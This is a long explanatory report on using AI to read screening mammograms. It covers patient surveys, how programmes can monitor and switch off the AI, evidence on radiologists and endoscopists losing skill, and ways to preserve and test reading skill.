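Most women accept AI reading their mammogram with a radiologist, but not alone. Singh, Crean and colleagues surveyed 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic for *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only 10.4% agreed to AI reading their mammogram alone, while 61% agreed to a radiologist and AI reading it together. Most would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate (66.1%) or more efficient (75.4%).

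American patients also seem to want a human to read their mammograms. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.4% of 518 women attending screening in Texas were comfortable with AI alone, and 71% preferred it as a second reader. In a larger Texas survey of 924 patients (HealthDay, *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation*, 2026), 6.6% supported AI as the sole reader (The ASCO Post, *Most Patients Support Use of AI in Mammogram Readings, Survey Reveals*). The two surveys probably overlap, because both questioned patients from the same medical centre between February and August 2023.

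Doubts about AI's accuracy explain only part of women's reluctance to let it read mammograms alone. In the survey by Ozcan and colleagues, 26% thought AI was worse than a radiologist at detecting cancer, 43% thought it was the same and 15% thought it was better. So most of the women who thought AI was at least as good still did not want it to read alone. Hussein, Rizk and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, asked 120 people at two English clinics what would make them more comfortable with AI. Of these, 78% said a clinician confirming its findings would, and 42% said large trials would.

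Most of the Australian women in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* thought that letting AI make final decisions went too far, and evidence of safety did not persuade those who believed that a human should read every mammogram. Women who took the shortage of radiologists seriously were more open to using fewer human readers.

These surveys let people ask for a radiologist without giving anything up. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) instead asked 802 Australians to choose repeatedly between two imaginary screening programmes that differed in features such as the AI's role, its accuracy, its owner and the wait for results. From these choices, researchers can calculate how much of one feature people would trade for another. One option, which the survey called triage, was AI-only clearance,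 in which specialists would examine only the women whom the AI did not rate as very low risk.

On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two readers if results came 10 days sooner, and AI-only clearance if they came 21 days sooner. Australian women now wait about 14 days, so no programme could speed up results enough to make up for AI-only clearance. Better accuracy would not have been enough either. In the statistical model, AI-only clearance lowered a programme's appeal by 0.628 points compared with two readers who could see the AI's results, and each additional 1% of radiologists whom the AI outperformed raised it by 0.022. The AI would have to outperform another 29% of radiologists to offset this, but the options in the survey spanned only 25 percentage points.

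The average combines three groups with different views. About 40% of participants cared most about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI-only clearance. Another 42% were averse to AI replacing people, and the remaining 18% objected to every role for AI, particularly AI-only clearance. Attitudes also vary between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes a Swedish study that found strong support even for fully autonomous AI, but most of the women in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any AI.

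The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude from these numbers. A question about AI as the "sole reader" does not distinguish a programme with no radiologists from one where radiologists read the most suspicious third of mammograms. Women might answer differently if told that the programme in AITIC found more cancers overall, or that it left about one known cancer for every 1,800 mammograms that nobody read. They may not believe the premise of "even if AI were more accurate". Women who prefer a radiologist would also not necessarily refuse screening without one.

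Many respondents were judging a change to a system they did not know. Only 21% of the Australians already knew that two radiologists read each mammogram, and three-quarters of the Texas women in the survey by Ozcan and colleagues knew little or nothing about AI. The surveys have other limits too. Only 14.8% of the women screened at the Texas clinic took part. The Irish respondents were attending a clinic for patients with symptoms or a raised risk, nearly a quarter had already had breast cancer, and nobody had piloted the questionnaire on patients. But surveys in several countries have found that few women want AI to read alone, and only a very large bias could have reduced majority support to 5 or 10%.

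The preference could affect women's health if it kept them from screening. Pearce and colleagues predicted that attendance would be 5.3% lower if AI replaced one reader than if it assisted two. They made no prediction for AI-only clearance, which participants liked less. In Córdoba, a 5% fall in attendance would have meant about 11 fewer screen-detected cancers, as many as the AI cleared. A 13% fall would have eliminated the AI strategy's advantage over ordinary double reading.

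People usually act more mildly than their survey answers suggest. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on live cases in London, only 43 women opted out, in a study with about 10,900 examinations. This is weak evidence about whether women would accept AI clearing mammograms without a human reader, because the AI had no influence on anyone's care. A programme that wanted to clear mammograms this way could offer a human reading to any woman who asked, and use the number of requests to gauge how strong the preference for a human reader is.

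### Control at the level of the programme

People could keep control of screening without deciding every case. A programme could set the AI's thresholds for each site, have people read a sample of the mammograms it clears, watch for changes after new equipment or software arrives, and switch the AI off if something goes wrong. These steps would let the programme control how many cancers the AI misses and how many false alarms it raises, though nobody could intervene for a particular woman whose mammogram the AI had cleared.

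As part of the AIMS research programme, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI live on 9,266 examinations at two services in London. The team had to raise the AI's thresholds after two weeks. It was too early to judge how many cancers the AI was missing, so they based the change on its recall rate, which was more than twice the first human reader's at both services.

The team had set the original thresholds using images from 2016, and several things had changed since then. Human readers had become less likely to recall healthy women, the mix of women was different, and the sites had newer X-ray machines. A change of machine alone can greatly affect how many examinations the AI marks for recall. In the study's older data, it marked 10.9% of examinations from a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% from its predecessor.

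AIMS shows that a programme can catch a bad threshold quickly, but the check worked because people had read the same mammograms. With AI-only clearance, most women's mammograms would have no human decision to compare with the AI's. The team's target also limited only how far the AI's recall rate could exceed the first reader's, not how far it could fall below it. If a new machine had made the scores too low, the AI's recall rate would have fallen and still passed the check. Under AI-only clearance, scores that are too low are the greater danger, because they lead the AI to clear women with cancer.

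Tracking the share of examinations that the AI clears would reveal some of these failures. If a programme screens 1,000 women a week and the AI normally clears 64%, chance alone would rarely move the weekly figure by more than about three percentage points. A jump to 75% after a software upgrade would stand out within days. Smaller changes would be harder to interpret, since Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week differences in the women who attended. The share cleared would barely move if the fault affected only cancers, which make up less than 1% of examinations.

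Auditing cleared mammograms can reveal missed cancers directly, but cancer is so rare among them that a small audit would find almost none. If Córdoba had audited 5% of its cleared examinations, or about 1,000, the auditors would have expected to find about 0.5 cancers on average, at AITIC's rate of one known cancer per 1,800. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled, they would need to audit around 16,000 examinations. Each would need two readers, because in AITIC usually only one of the two noticed the cancer. Those 32,000 readings would be about four-fifths of the work that clearance saved.

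The same audit would be a small task for a large programme. If England cleared 64% of the 2.15 million women it screens in a year, 16,000 examinations would be little more than 1% of those cleared. But a national sample would contain few images from any one clinic, so it could miss a problem caused by a new machine or software upgrade at a single clinic. A sensible compromise would be a permanent national audit plus a period of full human reading at any site that changes its equipment. The set-up phase at each EDITH centre, when two readers examine every mammogram, could serve as a model. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, also lists a plan for monitoring the AI after its introduction.

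Checking that the AI works equally well for different groups of women is harder still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, but their live study found 73 in total. At that rate, each group would need between 19,000 and 25,000 examinations, so getting a result for a small ethnic minority might take years. The NHS services in the study also did not always record ethnicity.

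The power to switch the AI off is the hardest part of human control to keep. In Córdoba, returning to ordinary double reading would have nearly tripled the number of readings, from 22,768 to 62,602. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower figure could not do that at short notice, so it would have to keep using a system it doubted or delay results. Keeping enough readers in reserve would use up part of the saving, and they would need regular work to stay in practice.

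AI-only clearance is therefore easiest to defend in a large programme that uses two-dimensional mammography, audits nationally and can bring its readers back. The programme would also need to decide in advance who is responsible for a cancer in a mammogram that nobody read. A small programme that has run out of readers has the strongest reason to use AI-only clearance, but it would also find it hardest to notice a failure or recover from one.

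## How reading skill is built and how AI could erode it

A programme that switches its AI off needs readers who can still read mammograms well without it. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how well these readers perform without AI after months of screening with it. The evidence on skill loss is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of reading volume and from colonoscopy, where doctors use a similar kind of AI.

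### Learning what normal looks like

Screening readers mostly look at healthy breasts. Healthy tissue varies widely and can resemble a tumour where layers overlap, so much of the skill is knowing what to ignore. Solveig Roth Hoff, who led a study of 121 Norwegian radiologists and almost 2.4 million readings, says in RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography* that more experienced readers are better at recognising normal mammograms. In her study, the false-positive rate was 6.7% for radiologists who had done 500 readings and 3.6% for those who had done 20,000, while sensitivity stayed at 88 to 89%. The study counted only readings from 2006 onwards, so some radiologists it classed as beginners may already have had long careers, which probably makes the effect of experience look smaller than it is.

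A small Spanish experiment found the same pattern. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely had a specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the seven who did not. Sensitivity was about the same (85% and 84%). Individual sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97%, so routine practice explains only a small part of the differences between readers.

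Feedback may help explain why practice reduces false alarms more than missed cancers. A reader who recalls a healthy woman can learn of the error within weeks, often at the recall clinic where the same radiologists work. Feedback on missed cancers is rarer and comes later.

Readers also learn from each other. Hoff describes consensus meetings as a place where less experienced radiologists can discuss their findings with senior colleagues. At the Aberdeen centre that de Vries and colleagues studied, inexperienced readers work in pairs with someone who has at least three years of reading experience. If AI takes over the second reading, inexperienced readers lose that partner.

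### What the volume studies show

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), the largest of these studies, covers 759 readers in the English programme, who examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women between 2014 and 2017. It used only the decisions they made as first reader, because a second reader who can see the first opinion may be influenced by it.

| Readings a year | Women the reader recalled | Share of those women with cancer |
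|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 17.0% |
| 15,000 | 3.8% | 19.9% |

Readers found about 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women regardless of how many mammograms they read, but the busiest readers' recall rate was a third lower than that of the least busy.

However, readers with 2,000 readings a year missed 0.97 cancers per 1,000 women that the other reader caught, compared with 0.46 for readers with 15,000 a year. Low-volume readers may therefore miss slightly more cancers, although the way centres pair readers and settle disagreements distorts this count. The difference matters for triage, where only one person reads most women's mammograms.

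The English study cannot show that reading more mammograms makes people better readers. Centres may give more work to readers who are already good. High-volume readers also have longer sessions, and there is reasonable evidence that specificity improves as a session goes on. The study had no data on readers' years of experience. It also had no data on interval cancers, so equal detection does not prove equal sensitivity.

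In Norway, the false-positive rate fell from 5.3% at 100 readings a year to 4% at 4,000. Detection began to drop above 10,000, a decline Hoff attributes to fatigue. Her team concluded that 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year is best, though AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* notes that the team could not account for radiologists' age, training or earlier experience. Of the 14 studies of volume and sensitivity cited in *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances*, eight found no link, five found sensitivity rose with volume, and one found a curved relationship.

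Official minimums reflect this uncertainty. The United States requires an average of 480 readings a year, Australia 2,000 and England 5,000. England's figure was originally based on expert opinion, and up to 1,000 of the readings can be mammograms of women with symptoms. A European guideline group suggests 3,500 to 11,000 readings a year, according to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences*.

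All these studies are limited as evidence about AI because they mostly compare people who read a lot with people who read less. The English and Norwegian studies did not test what happens when an experienced reader's volume suddenly halves. Someone who has already read 100,000 mammograms might lose very little skill.

### How AI changes a reader's year

AI can reduce the number of readings people do, change the mix of mammograms they read, and reduce how much independent judgement they use in each reading. A programme could introduce one of these changes without the others.

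Readers in the London study by Warren and colleagues averaged 6,000 readings a year. A 44% cut, as in the Swedish trial MASAI, would leave such a reader with 3,360. A 63.6% cut, as in the Spanish trial AITIC, which tested AI-only clearance, would leave about 2,180. The table assumes that the programme keeps all its readers and finds 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, as AITIC did with AI.

| Reading design | Readings a year | Cancers among them | Cancers per 1,000 readings | AI output visible while reading |
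|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 6,000 | 44 | 7 | No |
| AI advises both readers | 6,000 | 44 | 7 | Yes |
| AI replaces the second reader | 3,000 | 22 | 7 | No |
| AI triage, as in MASAI | 3,360 | about 41 | about 12 | Yes |
| AI-only clearance, as in AITIC | 2,180 | 44 | 20 | Yes |

(The triage row also assumes that nine in ten of these cancers get the highest AI score and so have two readers, which is close to the share that Lehnen and colleagues found in Germany.)

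Replacing the second reader with AI halves a reader's practice with both cancers and healthy breasts. Under AI-only clearance, each reader sees about as many cancers as before, because nearly all cancers are in the mammograms that people still read. But the number of normal mammograms each reader sees falls from about 5,960 a year to about 2,140, and those that remain are the ones the software rates as most suspicious. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (Goh, Goh and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that relying on AI could make readers less familiar with normal images. Given the drop in normal mammograms, this concern seems to apply most to AI-only clearance.

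If the English trend reflects cause and effect, reading 2,180 mammograms a year instead of 6,000 would raise a reader's recall rate from about 5.1% to about 5.8%, or seven more women recalled per 1,000 examined, with no change in detection. Arbitration would then remove some of those extra recalls. That harm would be modest, but the trend comes from readers who saw an ordinary mix of mammograms, and it may not hold for a mix with nearly three times as many cancers.

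Averages also don't show how few readings the lowest-volume readers would have left. In the London study, volumes ranged from 2,300 to 15,000 a year. After a cut as large as AITIC's, the busiest reader would have about 5,500 readings and the least busy fewer than 850. According to figures from Hovda and colleagues, 95 radiologists in Norway shared about 494,000 readings in 2024, an average of about 5,200 each. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce that average to about 2,600, well below the 4,000 that Hoff's team recommends.

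A programme could avoid the drop in volume by using fewer readers. Under AITIC's workload, 36 of every 100 readers could keep doing 6,000 readings a year each. They would each see about 120 cancers instead of 44, and might become very good at recognising cancer. But the other 64 would no longer read screening mammograms, and the programme would need them if the AI failed.

The loss of independent judgement is the hardest of these changes to measure. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent 43% less time on average on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal than on those without the tag. Many of the tagged examinations were presumably easy anyway, so the tag may not account for the whole difference. Still, a reader who glances at a mammogram to confirm a low score probably learns less from it than one who decides unaided. A review of AI in lung scans, *Impact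 of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, argues that radiologists preserve their skills if they read the scan before seeing the AI's marks. This is plausible, but the review did not measure it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The main direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that resembles one. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

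Four Polish centres began routinely using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). Doctors still did some examinations without it, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. They analysed 1,443 such examinations, performed by 19 experienced doctors between September 2021 and March 2022.

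The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true effect could be small. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the study compares two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall in detection. Patients may have come for different reasons in winter than in autumn. Workloads may have changed, or the patients doctors examined without AI may have differed from those they examined with it. The study had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI over the same months, which would have shown how much detection fell anyway.

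Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They could have searched less carefully when the software was off because they had got used to its help, or because those examinations felt less important. Budzyń and colleagues described a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". The result is the same for the patient, but a habit formed in three months might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

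*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review based on searches in July and August 2026, relies on this one study for its discussion of lost skill. It concludes that there is evidence that relying on AI can impair doctors' performance, but that this evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### A Norwegian trial found no loss

A later trial gave a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which can be recorded without a laboratory result.

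| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three declined, as would be expected by chance.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes final rates as low as 23%, so a fall of two to five percentage points would fit both sets of data, if the two measures of detection are treated as comparable, which is only roughly right. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have had little reason to start depending on it.

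Timing could explain the rest, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after doctors began using the software. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could have masked a loss of skill.

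### From colonoscopy to mammograms

In both colonoscopy and mammogram reading, a specialist searches images for something easy to overlook while software marks suspicious spots. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and Gommers and colleagues similarly found that radiologists searched less of the breast when they used AI.

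Mammography differs from colonoscopy in two ways. A colonoscopist steers the camera and can miss an adenoma by never pointing at it, while a mammogram reader gets the same four images with or without AI. Doctors also get regular practice at finding adenomas, which turn up in about a quarter of colonoscopies, whereas breast cancers turn up in fewer than one in 100 mammograms. That could make reading skill more fragile, because each reader sees few cancers, or less fragile, because readers have always had to keep searching through long runs of normal images.

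The rarity of cancer also makes skill loss harder to detect. If unaided detection fell by a fifth, as in Poland, a first reader in England would find about 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6. Researchers would need about 41,000 unaided readings from before AI was introduced and another 41,000 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. Seven average readers produce that many in a year, so the study is feasible, but only where readers still read some mammograms without AI.

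MASAI's 16 radiologists switched between sessions with AI and sessions without it, much as the Polish doctors did. If using AI in one session made them less careful in the next, the comparison group's mammograms were read less carefully than in ordinary double reading, and the trial's estimate of AI's advantage is too high. There is no evidence that this happened. A simple check would be to compare detection in that group at the start and end of the trial's 20 months. The same check would be possible in the British trial EDITH if its readers work in all three arms.

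### Can AI teach?

AI might instead make readers better. It responds to each mammogram straight away, and fatigue never stops it from pointing things out. Several studies have found that less experienced readers do better with it.

For *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read all the mammograms without AI, then again with AI after a month's break.

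| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nine junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Four senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| Four consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The residents (doctors still training as radiologists) gained most, without raising more false alarms. The consultants' gain could be due to chance, as could every group's gain in AUC, the study's main measure. Everyone read the same 500 cases first without AI and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

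*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a Romanian experiment in which ten residents, each with a year or less of breast imaging experience, graded 223 breasts and then reconsidered their grades after seeing an AI's output. They changed 9.7% of the grades. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, the residents recognised 72.0% on their own and 82.3% with AI. Their confidence also rose more often than it fell. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its grades without AI, so a second look alone may account for some of the change.

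General radiologists read about 70% of women's screening mammograms in the United States. In a study by McCabe and colleagues, 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they had AI and 4.99 with it, about the same as breast specialists with AI (4.76). Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. That is about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer, a better yield than their ordinary recalls. However, under the new workflow, a breast specialist also reviewed any examination that the software flagged as suspicious but the general radiologist cleared, so the specialists may have found some of the extra cancers. The lead author works for the company that makes the software, and the study had no data on interval cancers.

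None of these studies shows that AI teaches anyone to read, because none tested the readers without AI afterwards. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did, with seven inexperienced doctors. They found more polyps while using AI, but after it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

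### Which skills would still matter

Perhaps it doesn't matter how well people read without AI. If the software is always on, women only need the combination of reader and software to work, and MASAI suggests that it does. On this view, the fall in Poland matters only for patients examined without AI, and the remedy is to give them AI too.

Some skills will probably matter less. A programme that uses AI to clear most mammograms has little need for people who can read hundreds of plainly normal ones in a day. But the argument assumes that what a reader contributes with AI does not depend on what they could do without it, which seems wrong for several parts of the job.

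When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has to find it without help. Automation bias already makes readers prone to overlook these cancers. Weaker unaided skill would add to the problem, because a reader who does not assume an unmarked mammogram is normal still has to recognise the cancer.

Readers also need skill to reject false marks. They have to be familiar with normal tissue, and the volume studies suggest they gain this familiarity from practice. If the London arbitrators had seen fewer healthy breasts, they would probably have accepted more of the AI's false alarms.

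The software is also judged against human readers, as it was when Kelly and colleagues reset the AI's thresholds in London. If readers' recall rates gradually rose through lack of practice, an AI that raised too many false alarms would pass the same check.

Doctors would also have to read without AI the mammograms that the software cannot process, such as those of women with breast implants. If these made up 8.7% of the total, as in the London study, the average reader in a programme with AI triage would do about 520 unaided readings a year, with perhaps four cancers among them. This would provide some practice, but on unusual mammograms. Like the Polish patients, these women would be examined without AI by doctors who use it for nearly everyone else.

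An AI outage would be a harder test for readers. Under AITIC's AI strategy, the programme recalled about 15% of the women whose mammograms people read, because the AI had already cleared the rest. If the software failed, the same readers would have to read every mammogram, including thousands of plainly normal ones the AI used to clear, and would need to recall only about 5% of the women. Nobody has tested whether they would adjust within a day or take months.

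The case for letting readers' unaided skill fade is strongest where AI is reliable, covers every woman and has a backup. No screening programme meets all three conditions yet.

### Readers who never learn without AI

Experienced readers who get out of practice can try to regain the skill they had, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial offers some hope that recovery is quick or that little is lost. A doctor who has only ever read with AI would have no earlier skill in reading without it to regain.

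We can learn almost nothing about such readers from the trials. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists among the trial's limitations. The London readers, nearly all of them new to AI, had between 3 and 36 years of experience. The general radiologists in the American study had a median of 19 years. When these people overruled the software or found a cancer it had missed, they were using skills they had built without it. As they retire, the results will apply to fewer of the people reading mammograms.

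Lower volumes would also slow training. In an editorial on the Norwegian volume study, Rosenberg points out that false-positive rates stay high for a radiologist's first 20,000 mammograms. At 6,000 readings a year, a new reader takes a little over three years to reach that number. With MASAI's cut in readings it would take six years, and with AITIC's more than nine. Old mammograms with known outcomes could make up some of the difference, but a trainee would have to read thousands of them.

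Research on trainees has barely begun to address this. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review from October 2026, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI. It names the effect of AI on trainees' later unaided work as the priority for future research.

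With so few readings, a programme might not know whether a new reader had become competent. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a reader needs about 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone can say with 95% confidence that their performance is adequate. AITIC's cut would leave the average reader about 600 short of that number. The higher share of cancers among the remaining mammograms would help in one respect, because each reader would still see about 44 cancers a year. But the benchmarks come from readers of ordinary screening mammograms, so a programme with AI-only clearance would need new benchmarks.

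## How programmes can keep and test reading skill

Most safeguards for reading skill were developed for people reading without AI. Programmes set minimum reading volumes, give readers test sets of old mammograms and review missed cancers. Some of these checks work less well once AI takes over part of the reading.

### Minimum volumes

The NHS Breast Screening Programme's September 2024 guidance on image reading sets a minimum for England. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* only suggest a range. American radiologists work under a federal regulation, *Quality standards*, published in the eCFR.

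| | Readings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| England | 5,000 a year, at least 4,000 of them screening mammograms and 1,500 as first reader | Required; services check at least quarterly |
| EU guidelines | 3,500 to 11,000 a year | Suggested, on evidence of very low certainty |
| United States | 960 in 24 months | Required; readers who fall short must requalify under supervision |

(Another passage in the English guidance puts the minimum for first readings at 1,000.)

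A reader with 6,000 readings a year, the London average, meets all three standards. With AI as second reader, AI triage or AI-only clearance, that reader would do between 2,180 and 3,360 a year. That is below the English standard and the European range, but still more than four times the American minimum.

The English guidance, the European recommendations on AI and the American rules on personnel do not explain how to count readings that AI has sorted or supported. The American rule counts examinations that a physician has "interpreted or multi-read", which presumably includes one read with AI support but not one that the AI cleared alone. The European guidelines suggest AI support for two readers and advise against a single reader with AI. Following that advice would not lower anyone's reading volume, so the question hardly arises there, but it becomes pressing in designs that reduce the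 number of examinations people read.

To keep everyone above 5,000 readings, a programme could use only about 67 of every 100 readers under triage and 44 under AI-only clearance. But a reader could meet any of these minimums by glancing at thousands of mammograms with low AI scores. Counting unaided readings separately would prevent this, though the evidence on volume is too weak to show how many unaided readings a reader needs.

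### Sessions without AI

The most direct way to keep up unaided reading is to set aside some ordinary screening sessions for it. A programme in which AI replaces the second reader hardly needs such sessions, because the remaining reader decides without seeing the AI's output. Programmes that use triage or an advisory system need them more, because the output is available for nearly every mammogram.

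If a programme with triage like that in the Swedish trial MASAI kept one day in ten for ordinary double reading, it would cut readings by 40% instead of 44%, and the average reader would do 600 readings a year without AI. Only four or five of those readings would be of women with cancer, so readers would mostly practise recognising healthy breasts.

Part of the downside of AI-free days would fall on the women screened then. If detection with and without AI differed as much as in MASAI, the programme would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 10,000 women screened on those days, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

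A programme could avoid most of this loss by running the AI in the background and showing its results only after the reader has recorded a decision. Disagreements would go to arbitration. But this takes longer. In the review of lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, checking the software's marks after an unaided reading added an average of 78 seconds per scan, although chance could explain the difference. A mammogram has far fewer images, so the delay should be shorter.

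There is little direct evidence that AI-free sessions preserve skill. The British trial EDITH may provide some, because every centre runs all three arms and so has no AI on about a third of clinic days. Its secondary outcomes, listed in the ISRCTN registry, include reader behaviour and performance, and how these vary with reading volume, experience and time on task.

### One reader sees too few cancers

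A programme can't find a small decline by watching one reader's results. An average London reader would see about 48 detectable cancers a year. The reader would find about 41 of them at a sensitivity of 85%, and about 38 at 80%. In a typical year, chance alone changes the number found by two or three, which is as much as this decline would. The number of detectable cancers also varies by chance, and a change from 41 one year to 55 the next would not be unusual.

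To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, a programme would need about 900 cancers from before the change and another 900 from after it. One reader would take 19 years to see each set of 900. Twenty similar readers would together see that many in a year, so their pooled results could show that the group's sensitivity had fallen, but not which readers had got worse.

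English guidance advises caution with figures from fewer than 1,000 first readings and recommends at least 3,000 over three years. Even 3,000 readings include only about 24 cancers. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training programmes for screening readers, estimates that audits can take several years to gather enough data to judge a reader against national standards.

Pooling also needs unaided readings, and a programme that never switches its AI off has none.

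### Test sets with known answers

Test sets address the shortage by showing readers many cancers in a few hours. All UK screening readers must take part in one such scheme, PERFORMS, which releases 60 cases, many of them difficult, twice a year. According to Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*, two of these sets together contained 70 breasts with cancer, more than the average reader would see in a year of screening. The Australian equivalent, BREAST, has about 20 cancers in each set of 60 and gives readers their results as soon as they finish. *Radiologist Self-training* reports that a set takes about two hours and is free to readers in the national programme.

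PERFORMS can tell beginners from experienced readers, at least as groups. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, compared 59 newcomers with 726 established readers on the same cases. The newcomers' sensitivity was 73% and the others' 86%. (The abstract also calls the newcomers' specificity lower, but its own figures show it slightly higher, 85.9% against 83.6%.)

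Test scores are a much poorer guide to how one person reads in the clinic. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, matched the test scores of 447 readers to three years of their real results. Readers with high detection rates did better on the test than those with low detection and low specificity. The link was statistically significant but small. The published test statistic implies that a reader's category in the clinic accounted for about 4% of the variation in test scores. Some of that weakness must come from the clinic data, because three years of one reader's cancers are a noisy measure.

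Readers also behave differently when they know they are taking a test, because they expect cancers and look for them. The 552 people who read the two PERFORMS sets cleared only about 76% of the breasts without cancer, whereas English first readers clear roughly 95% of healthy women. Someone who has grown careless through relying on AI might therefore concentrate during the test, score well and go back to skimming afterwards.

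Test sets may improve reading, but this is less certain. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set that concentrated on harmless features, to reduce false alarms. Chen, James and colleagues found that 317 readers recalled significantly fewer cases in the test round after this set than in the round before it (*Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, 2023). Both rounds were tests, so the result may not carry over to actual screening.

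Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, looked at clinic results instead. They followed 41 Australian readers for two years on either side of the year each first took a BREAST set. Median detection rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 readings, but chance could explain the rise (p = 0.06), and this analysis had no comparison group. The 28 readers who improved started with low detection rates and the 13 who declined started with high ones, a pattern that random variation would produce even without training.

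The readers who improved seem to have become readier to recall women, not better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Those with high sensitivity and low specificity on the test later improved most in the clinic, while AUC, which measures how well readers tell cancer from healthy tissue, had almost no relation to the change. However, Qenam and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers who had taken a test set improved more than colleagues who had not, provided they read at least 2,000 mammograms a year.

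At about four hours per reader a year, the schemes are cheap enough to justify on measurement alone.

### Feedback on missed cancers and rejected flags

Mammogram readers in England must take part in reviews of interval cancers. They can also look up their own false alarms and their "discrepant" cancers, which they passed as normal but the programme found anyway. The other reader catches most of these. Under AI triage, only one person reads each low-scoring mammogram, so cancers missed there would not appear among the reader's discrepant cancers. These are also the cancers that the AI's score did not help the reader find.

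AI makes a new kind of feedback possible, on flags that people rejected. At the rate that Warren and colleagues found in London, a centre that screens 20,000 women a year would wrongly overrule the AI in about 40 cancer cases annually, and in roughly half of them the AI would have marked the right place. Those 20 or so cases would be enough to review about two at each monthly meeting. The centre would have to store every AI mark and every human decision, then link them to diagnoses made up to three years later.

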